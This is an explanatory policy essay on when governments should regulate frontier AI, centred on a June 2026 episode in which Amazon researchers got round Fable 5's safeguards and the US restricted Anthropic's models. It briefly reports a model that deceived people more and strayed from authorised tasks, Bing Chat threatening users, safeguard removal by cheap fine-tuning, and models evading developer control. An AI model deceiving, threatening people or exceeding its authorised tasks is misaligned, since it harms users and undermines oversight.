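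The biggest reason for their forecast is a report on Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4 per cent in even the most aggressive of their own models.

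This is a lot to rest on one estimate for one company. METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure between 1.3 and 3, and at the bottom of that range AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry, warn of possible errors in their modelling, and could not firmly explain why their earlier model had been wrong. But they also extrapolated several other trends, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and most of these simple methods gave a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher.

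Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep speeding up AI research for long with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence and gives it a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent.

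The two sides disagree less than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest, because automating AI research is a much narrower achievement than automating all work. Their probabilities for the next few years are a better comparison. If an agency began a rule in December 2026 and took the average time Public Citizen found, it would finish in mid-2029. That would be well after AI had taken over AI research if the AI Futures Project is right. If Erdil is right, the rule would probably arrive in time, but the chance of it being too late could be as high as one in five, which is still a large risk.

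Forecasts also change faster than laws. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writes that superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away earlier in the year, but now expects it by 2030. If a legislature set a date for new controls, that date might be badly wrong before the law took effect, so it would do better to tie the controls to what models can do.

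### How much evidence is enough?

The first step in responding is to agree on the evidence, and that step has no deadline. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and too late, and warned that after a sudden leap in capabilities it might be impossible to reduce the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopted the idea. In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel similarly warned that governments may not get clear evidence until they can no longer use it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

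METR's work at Anthropic shows how long it can take to gather good evidence. Its staff spent three months inside the company, with access that few governments have, and still could not tell whether the pace of progress had risen by a third or tripled. An official who required certainty would have needed a second study, and by the time it was finished, the models it described would have been a generation old.

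Companies that would lose from regulation can exploit this uncertainty. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes British American Tobacco's campaign to deny that the health risks of smoking were urgent and to delay action on them. It also notes that early studies of global warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone had detected it. The United States acted on such a prediction in 1978, when it banned most aerosol sprays that contained chlorofluorocarbons, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. That decision was easier than most decisions about AI because chemists understood the reaction and manufacturers had substitutes.

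The paper recommends starting with rules about process, which help governments identify and study risks, and arguing about the substance of regulation later, with better information. This would improve the evidence, but someone would still have to decide when there was enough of it.

The dilemma is worse for slow governments. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when some measurable ability reaches 100, and that ability doubles every nine months. A government that needs six months to respond has to start when the ability reaches 63. A government that needs three years has to start at about 6, when models would still look harmless and there would be very little evidence of danger. To be safe, it would have to regulate long before it saw any danger, which is close to pre-emptive control. Monitoring first therefore makes sense only for a government that can act quickly.

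Some developers already allow for this. Bengio and colleagues note that Google's safety framework includes "alert thresholds", which its models should reach before they become dangerous. In 2025 several companies also strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Acting on that basis is much faster than waiting for proof, but it will produce more false alarms.

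### Ways to respond faster

Suppose a government takes three years to respond: six months to agree on the evidence, twelve to obtain legal authority, twelve to write the rule, four in court and two to begin enforcement. These invented figures give a rough idea of what different reforms could achieve. The last column shows how much a quantity that doubles every nine months would grow in the remaining time.

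| Reform | Assumed effect | Remaining lag | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 36 months | 16 times |
| Standing expert staff | Agreeing and writing take half as long | 27 months | 8 times |
| Thresholds that agencies can update | The agency already has authority | 24 months | 6.3 times |
| Private regulators under government supervision | Authority exists, and writing takes four months | 16 months | 3.4 times |
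| Emergency powers | Authority exists, and writing takes two months | 14 months | 2.9 times |
| Triggers written into law | Evidence, authority and wording are settled in advance | 6 months | 1.6 times |

**Expert staff** save the least time in this example but carry the smallest risk of abuse. They can judge a worrying test result without first hiring someone to explain it, and they can draft rules before anyone needs them. But Winter and Bullock warn that recruiting them takes years. Private salaries can exceed government pay by orders of magnitude, and staff who hope to work for a developer later may hesitate to offend it. Even excellent staff cannot act without legal authority.

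**Updatable thresholds** let an agency extend existing duties to new models without new legislation. This is faster than passing a bill, as Winter and Bullock argued about SB 1047, only if the agency can use a quick procedure. An ordinary federal rule takes two and a half years or more, while California passed SB 53 in less than a year.

An agency can act quickly by issuing a rule first and taking comments afterwards. GAO reported in 2012 that agencies that skipped the usual comment period often did so this way, and frequently changed or finalised their rules in response to the comments. According to Legis1's summary of a later GAO review, 99 per cent of such interim rules now ask for comments, but a third of expedited rules lack a complete economic analysis. Companies would have to obey a new threshold before they could point out its mistakes. The Supreme Court has also limited how much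 power Congress can give agencies, so a very open-ended definition might not survive a legal challenge.

A government's ability to act in time also depends on which parts of a law an agency can change. The European Commission can amend many of the AI Act's annexes, but not the decision to regulate models instead of the companies that make them. Winter and Bullock report that it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one, with all the duties that follow. The Commission cannot resolve that uncertainty by adjusting a threshold.

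**Private regulators** could write and revise detailed rules faster than a government agency because they can pay market salaries and adopt new tools quickly. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has proposed such a system, as have Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who call theirs "regulatory markets". In both proposals, the government licenses and supervises the private regulators. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient one. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products and could take their business elsewhere. The government could withdraw the licence of a regulator that was too lenient, but only if it had enough experts to recognise the leniency.

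**Emergency powers** are fast because the legislature grants the authority in advance and officials can skip most of the procedure. They are also the easiest to abuse, so Winter and Bullock do not propose extending them. They acknowledge, however, that a government might urgently need to cut a developer out of defence supply chains or force it to change a model.

An expiry date limits the damage only if renewal is difficult. Under US law a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. A rule that restrictions on AI end after, say, 90 days unless Congress votes to extend them would be a much stronger check. But Congress passes few laws, so it might let a justified restriction lapse while a dangerous model was still in use. One answer is to let a court briefly extend the restriction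 if the government can show that the danger remains.

**Triggers written into law** save the most time because legislators decide in advance what evidence counts and what happens next. They turn developers' voluntary if-then commitments into legal duties. The six-month figure in the table depends on everyone being able to tell when a model has reached the trigger, and Anthropic's experience with ambiguous tests makes that doubtful. A lawsuit over what a test result means could use up much of the time saved.

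Triggers can also go off by mistake. If ten developers each release four models a year, and a test wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe models, it will stop about two safe models a year. The law could instead pause a flagged release for 30 days while an independent team runs a different test. If the two tests made their mistakes independently, both would flag the same safe model only about once in ten years. Each false alarm on the first test would delay the release by a month, and a dangerous model would stay off the market during the pause. The pause would offer less protection against a model the developer was already using internally, unless the law covered internal use as well.

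## What happened when the US government acted on a suspected danger in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government restricted two frontier models about a day after hearing of a weakness in one of them. It had no AI-specific law to rely on and had not published any criteria for deciding when a model was too dangerous. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had declined to sign an order on voluntary testing because he thought it might cause American companies to lose their lead.

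### From a warning to an executive order

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. One example in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided not to release the model publicly. It gave access to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

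Officials grew worried, and in May the White House drafted an executive order under which developers could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 90 days before they gave it to outside partners. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to PBS's *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI chief.

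On 2 June Trump signed a very similar text as Executive Order 14409. One change shortened the review from 90 days to 30. Both versions were voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing, as Lennett points out, so even the 90-day review would have delayed only developers who agreed to it.

The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells federal agencies to set up the following process.

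1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

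The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public could wait longer. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval. But it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the process. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order itself does not define a covered frontier model. When Anthropic released its next models on 9 June, the government therefore had no agreed threshold to apply to them.

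### Three days on the market

Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners who defend computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives most of the following timeline, in Washington time.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
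| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers have got round Fable 5's safeguards |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to one of them |
| 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
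| 5.21 pm | Anthropic receives a letter imposing export controls |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access |

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in the letter that Anthropic needed a licence before it could give either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the American security teams that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws.

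The detection lag was about two days and the response lag about one. The government was fast partly because Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, detected the weakness. At least five other companies also called officials that night and the next morning. A weakness that no outside company had looked for might have stayed hidden much longer.

### The government's case

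The administration never published a full explanation, so its case has to be pieced together from the letter, unnamed officials and David Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council of science advisers.

Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He named this risk because the rule he was using requires it, but he gave no supporting facts.

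Sacks said the next day that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the barrier between the public model and the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the government acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Sacks thought it inconsistent for Anthropic to dismiss a way round the safeguards as minor after warning Washington about what Mythos could do.

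In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), another official gave a different condition for lifting the restriction, saying the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own systems. Anthropic could meet Sacks's condition through better engineering, but it could not strengthen the government's systems. So for the first days, neither the company nor its customers could tell what would end the restriction.

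The news site Semafor reported a third possible motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the weakness in Fable 5. If the suspicion was correct, repairing Fable 5 would have done little good, because a group with access to Mythos would not need to bypass Fable's safeguards.

### Anthropic's objection

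Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block dangerous releases, and in the same month it repeated a call for a global pause in AI development. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it objected to the evidence and procedure. Officials had described one narrow weakness to the company, and only verbally. Anthropic expected that every developer's safeguards had weaknesses of this kind, and argued that a general standard of withdrawing models over one such weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

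Anthropic also tested whether the weakness mattered. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including one of its own small models and one from a Chinese company. A foreign intelligence service that could get the same help from a Chinese model would have gained very little from Fable 5.

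Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (AsiaOne, 2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day.

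On the public evidence, the government's case about this weakness looks poor. But much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Moussouris had received the Amazon report from the company. The comparison with other models also covers only what Amazon's researchers tried, so it cannot show what a patient attacker would have achieved with the same method. Officials may also have had secret evidence, but people outside government cannot count it in their favor when officials have not described it.

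Even weak evidence can justify a short pause. Suppose that keeping Fable 5 offline cost $50 million a day and that an attack using the model would do $20 billion of damage. A two-day pause to check the report would cost $100 million, so it would be worthwhile if it had more than a 0.5 per cent chance of preventing the attack. Nineteen days offline would cost $950 million, so the chance would have to be almost 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that keeping the model offline for that long needed much better evidence than taking it offline in the first place. Testing the same requests on other models is fairly quick, and officials should have used the result to decide whether to continue the restriction.

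### "No law. No process. No oversight."

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Dawn, an export-control expert said the department had never before used this power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Other experts doubted that it applied, because customers use these models over the internet and the export regulations do not control remote access. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also describes the step as unprecedented and legally questionable. Anthropic obeyed within hours, so the measure took effect without the government first having to win that argument in court.

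Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the evidence of a military intelligence risk, the criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that Congress set for controlling emerging technologies, and whether other models on the market could do the same things.

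Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, answered some of these points at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he confirmed other departments had not carried out a review and said the law did not require one for this kind of letter. An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said the government had made its own assessment of the risks. He indicated that the analysis was a matter for CAISI, the testing centre, whose independence has since come into doubt.

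Anthropic's later account is hard to reconcile with this. The company says CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards may still have one serious gap, but CAISI has published no assessment that would settle the matter.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that officials were choosing company by company who could use the newest models: "No law. No process. No oversight." "No law" is a little too strong, because the department did cite one. Her complaint about process is harder to answer. The government moved quickly because one department could act without first consulting the others, publishing its reasons or hearing the company's technical evidence. A statute could allow the same speed and require those steps within,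 say, a week of the order.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and to its foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed offline despite its stronger safeguards, which is understandable because a short list of known organisations is easier to vet than hundreds of millions of members of the public. A Commerce Department spokesman, quoted by Fortune (2026), presented the two weeks of work as a success for American leadership and security.

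The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for weaknesses and fix them, help write standards for later models, and tell officials about any malicious use it found (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which remains a small inconvenience for users.

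Lutnick announced in a post that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order that disclaimed any system of approval.

### OpenAI's limited release

On 26 June, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers with the Trump administration's approval. OpenAI explains in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it limited the release at the government's request and hopes such requests will not become "the long-term default". The model became generally available on 9 July, according to Polinder (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna*.

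The public therefore waited 13 days, but the government may not have caused the whole delay. OpenAI also gave its own reasons for releasing the model in phases. It was unsure what people might do with the model combined with other tools, and it wanted to learn whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work.

The restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 was a response to a suspected danger, which is how a monitor-first approach is meant to work. With GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, nobody had announced a specific danger, and OpenAI's own tests put the model below the company's highest threshold for hacking risk. Holding back a model until officials are satisfied with it is much closer to pre-emptive control, even if the company formally agrees.

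OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. One person familiar with the first case told Axios that it had created "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now defy the White House. Kessler made a similar point to Congress when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". The voluntary framework is therefore backed by a threat, and developers have to guess when the government would carry it out.

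### Did the restrictions slow AI development?

The government's actions clearly delayed releases, but there is no good evidence that they slowed the development of new models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) asserts that restricting models just before release does not slow frontier development, but this is an expert's judgement, not a measurement.

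Anthropic continued to produce models. By 6 October it was offering security professionals Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and METR later estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. We can't tell from either fact how fast it would have moved without the June order, and an effect of a few days would be too small to see in either.

The order could have slowed research in two ways. First, Anthropic's foreign employees lost the right to use its best model for 14 days. If 40 per cent of its researchers were foreign nationals and the new model made them 10 per cent more productive than the older one, the company would have lost about half a day of research. Second, senior technical staff had to negotiate with officials and build a new filter. This probably slowed research more, although some of those people would have been working on safeguards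 anyway. Anthropic had already doubled its team for this work in the month before launch.

The companies' own decisions led to some longer delays than the government's.

| Release | Who chose the delay | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A Mythos-class model for the public | Anthropic | 9 weeks, from the announcement of 7 April to 9 June |
| Mythos 5, to the first approved organisations | The government | 14 days |
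| Fable 5 | The government | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, at the government's request | 13 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| Anthropic's delay in November | Anthropic | 6 weeks |

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

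A company that delays a model's launch does less damage than a government that withdraws the model afterwards, because customers have not yet built anything on it. The company also has the test results, but it decides for itself how much risk to accept, and most of that risk falls on other people. These delays are evidence that some developers will give up weeks of sales for safety, but weaker evidence of what developers would do without government pressure, since after June a company that released a model with known problems had reason to fear a letter from the Commerce Department.

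The unpredictability may have had the larger effect on business. Chatham House calls the policy volatile and bad for investors, though it offers no figures. The direct loss looks bearable for a frontier developer. If it expected one launch in ten to end in a 19-day withdrawal, it would lose about two days per launch on average. A small firm whose only product runs on the withdrawn model is worse off, because it may have nothing to sell for nearly three weeks.

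The June order also shut out foreign governments. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer. Chatham House argues that excluding allied governments and their safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone needs to prepare for a crisis. In that respect the order made monitoring worse, since it excluded some of the people best able to look for further weaknesses.

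### A framework nobody could read

Clear criteria would have helped with most of these problems, and Executive Order 14409 was supposed to produce some. The administration roughly met its deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that on 3 August an official confirmed the voluntary framework was final but declined to describe its contents. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it.

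There is a reasonable argument for keeping the benchmark secret, because developers could train their models to do well on a published test and the questions might give hackers ideas. But without revealing any test questions, the government could publish who decides, how long a decision may take, what evidence the developer gets to see and how it can appeal. Some developers may have learned these things at a private meeting with officials in August, but a start-up that was not invited would still face regulatory uncertainty.

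Anthropic has proposed that the industry agree on how to judge weaknesses in safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale with four criteria: how much an attacker gains compared with existing tools, how many kinds of attack the weakness helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on at least the first two. The government could use such a scale to trigger restrictions if it set the threshold score in advance. But the companies drafting the scale would have their own safeguards rated on it, and a developer that scored its own weaknesses would have a reason to score them low.

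Some proposals would therefore bring in outside assessors. The draft Great American AI Act provides for audits and security testing of frontier models, and the Congressional Research Service mentions another bill that would require some AI models to be evaluated before deployment. No neutral party judged the dispute in June. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, Amazon had made the complaint and was also a major investor, and the government was already fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts. An assessor with no stake in the outcome could have run Amazon's requests on other models and published the result within days, leaving out the dangerous details.

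## When is it better to control AI before danger is detected?

Some dangers do permanent harm before a government can detect them and respond. Monitoring can prevent that harm only if detection and response together take less time than the harm takes to become permanent. In June 2026 they took about three days, but a response that needed a new law could take years. The precautionary argument is that some AI systems could do permanent harm so quickly that even good monitoring would fail to prevent it.

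| Danger | Likely *W* | Can officials remove the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring software that discriminates | Months or years, since courts can compensate victims | Yes, employers can replace it |
| A model on a company's servers that helps hackers | Days to months | Yes, the company can switch it off |
| Published weights of a model that can guide a novice in making a pathogen | Hours until copies are beyond recall, longer until an attack | No |
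| A model that evades its developer's control | Unknown | Perhaps not |

The first clear evidence of danger may be the disaster itself. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Those missions were weak evidence of safety, because even if every flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, there would be a 39 per cent chance of nine safe flights in a row. If developers released 40 frontier models without a catastrophe, each release could still have had as much as a 7 per cent chance of causing one. Even that figure assumes that new models are no more dangerous than old ones.

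Challenger is an imperfect example, because more monitoring would not have saved the crew. Engineers had seen damage to the rocket's seals and advised against launching in the cold, but managers overruled them.

Developers also gain from speed while other people bear most of the risk. Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects to earn $10 billion from a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, five times the earnings. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion and it still expects to profit from releasing the model. Monitoring leaves this incentive in place until officials find the danger.

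Pre-emptive control is the better choice when all of these conditions hold:

- The possible harm is large and irreversible.
- The government would probably detect the danger too late, or respond too slowly once it had.
- Some rule would prevent much of the harm, and officials could enforce it.
- The rule would cost less than the harm it prevented.

The third condition is just as important as the first two, although advocates of control often concentrate on those. In the earlier example with invented numbers, early control that prevented only half the harm was no better than doing nothing.

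British government experts have added to the case that detection is poor. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter of 29 November in which the heads of the UK AI Security Institute told the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. This supports precaution, but it also makes the third condition harder to meet, because the only way a law can require a safeguard that nobody has invented is to forbid the model.

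### Do demands for evidence entrench inaction?

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply that evidence of danger may be scarce even if the danger is real. Companies publish selectively. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Researchers prefer to study harms that are easy to measure, and many work for AI companies or receive funding from them.

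They therefore want governments to use laws to produce the evidence. They distinguish "substantive" rules, such as a ban on a food ingredient, from "process" rules, such as a requirement for nutrition facts on the packet. All 15 of their proposals are process rules. For example, developers would have to register frontier models and document how they could shut them down. Courts could compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, so a company that took fewer precautions than its rivals would face a greater risk from lawsuits.

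This is a strong argument for compulsory monitoring but not for licences. The paper concedes that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. One of the main articles it criticises, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, would require strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies. The two sides could agree on most of the 15 proposals and still disagree about licensing.

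The comparison with tobacco is weaker. Casper and his co-authors print statements against action on tobacco, climate change and AI side by side, and invite readers to guess which is which. The statements are strikingly similar, but this does not show whether a call for more evidence is a stalling tactic. By 1965 there was already strong statistical evidence that smoking caused cancer, while the evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe is much less direct.

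### Stopping dangerous models before anyone builds them

Most proposals for control apply before release. David Janků's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, argues that this is too late for some dangers. Even if a company decides not to release a dangerous model, somebody could steal it. In 2023 Meta's LLaMA model leaked online after Meta gave it to selected researchers. People can also make a model more dangerous after it has been tested. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards with as little as $200 of further training.

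Janků adds that competition makes companies careless. Before one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overcautious compared with its competitors. Janků wants governments to define which systems are too risky to develop and to demand safety guarantees before development starts.

The argument from theft is sound because rules about release don't prevent theft. But the argument also supports strict security standards, which would cost far less than a ban on development. The $200 attack is mainly a problem for models with published weights, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse to retrain it for a customer.

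Requiring developers to guarantee safety before they build a model is the least practical part of the proposal. Developers can forecast fairly well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but not which dangerous skills it will have. An honest developer could therefore promise very little before training, so the requirement would in effect limit the size of models. Governments may have good reason to want such a limit, but they should debate it openly as a limit on size.

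### Would governments rally in time?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to halt work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but they doubt that politicians will act in time. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (If Anyone Builds It), they write that policymakers they meet in Washington often think the companies have AI under control, while people in the industry expect regulation to solve the problem. They criticise Google's chief executive for calling the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but expecting humanity to rally as the risk rises.

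Humanity can rally only if people can see the risk rising and respond in time. In the cases where precaution matters most, they can do neither. Google's chief executive was in effect assuming that monitoring would work.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on their own conversations from before September 2025. Politicians have since become much more concerned. The US government forced a model offline within a day of a warning. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a backlash against AI partly defined the November midterm elections and that the Democrats' leader in the House had promised to make AI regulation a top priority.

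Their complaint that each side waits for the other has held up better. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that British prime minister Andy Burnham asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November what governments should be doing. Two days later, OpenAI wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

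### Licences, tests, limits and pauses

Advocates of control propose several different measures, which require officials to know different things.

| Measure | What developers may not do | What officials must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Release a model without running the tests | Whether the tests were thorough and honest |
| Licence | Train or release a model without permission | Whether the model is safe enough |
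| Limit on capability | Build a model above a set level | How capable the model is |
| Pause | Train or release new models for a time | When to begin and when to end it |

A limit on capability is in one way easier to administer than a licence, because officials need only measure what a model can do, not decide whether its safeguards are adequate. But a limit stops powerful models that would have been harmless.

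A pause is simple to start, but it is hard to decide when it should end. If it ends on a fixed date, developers can wait it out without making anything safer. If it ends when they have adequate safeguards, someone has to decide what counts as adequate, and the pause becomes a form of licensing.

Chip factories would also keep working during a pause. At the recent rate of growth, quarterly sales of AI computing power would be 2.5 times as high after a one-year pause. Developers could then start much larger training runs than the ones they had stopped, and capabilities might jump. A government could avoid this by limiting how much larger each new run may be than the last.

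### Four replies to precaution

**A government that regulates AI before danger is detected must still decide what to regulate.** An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that many bills treat AI as a static technology and define it in ways that may not cover future models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that this was once a serious problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 his company expected grave risks but did not know what form they would take. Laws written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic supported only transparency.

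Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules on hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. This answers the objection well for hacking, because Claude Mythos Preview demonstrated the danger, but less convincingly for biological weapons, a risk he says "may soon follow".

Amodei's change of mind is partly a success for monitoring, since the company waited, learned and then asked for control. But he also fears that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. This history therefore supports the critics of early rules, who argue that waiting helps show what to regulate, but it also supports the advocates of precaution, who warn that governments respond slowly.

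**Strict national rules may move development abroad.** There is little evidence that frontier developers would leave, but they already have foreign rivals, so a country acting alone can delay a danger by no more than the length of its lead. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and Congress stops them from training new models for two years. Rivals that continue at the same speed would reach the American level after six months. During the other 18 months, they may build more dangerous models, and the American pause would not prevent it.

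Abiri also starts from the fact that leads in AI last only months, but concludes that a country that gives up safety rules to stay ahead gains only a brief advantage, and that if every country does so, they all end up less safe. Abiri calls this "mutually assured deregulation". Short leads make deregulation less rewarding, but they also make national controls less effective, and both points favour rules that several countries share. Abiri also claims that investment flows towards regulated markets, which is a much stronger claim than the mixed evidence from Europe supports.

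**Licensing can protect incumbents.** Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. The fixed cost of a licence would burden small developers most, as similar costs did in other regulated industries. Exempting smaller models, as Amodei's proposal does, would largely address this problem.

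Even with an exemption, an agency that decides who may release a model could favour companies it knows, and those companies would probably help write its standards. Amodei asks for safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. That request needs to be much more specific, because in June 2026 the Commerce Department kept the right to change the list of approved Mythos 5 customers at any time. At a minimum, the law should require published criteria and allow a quick appeal to a court.

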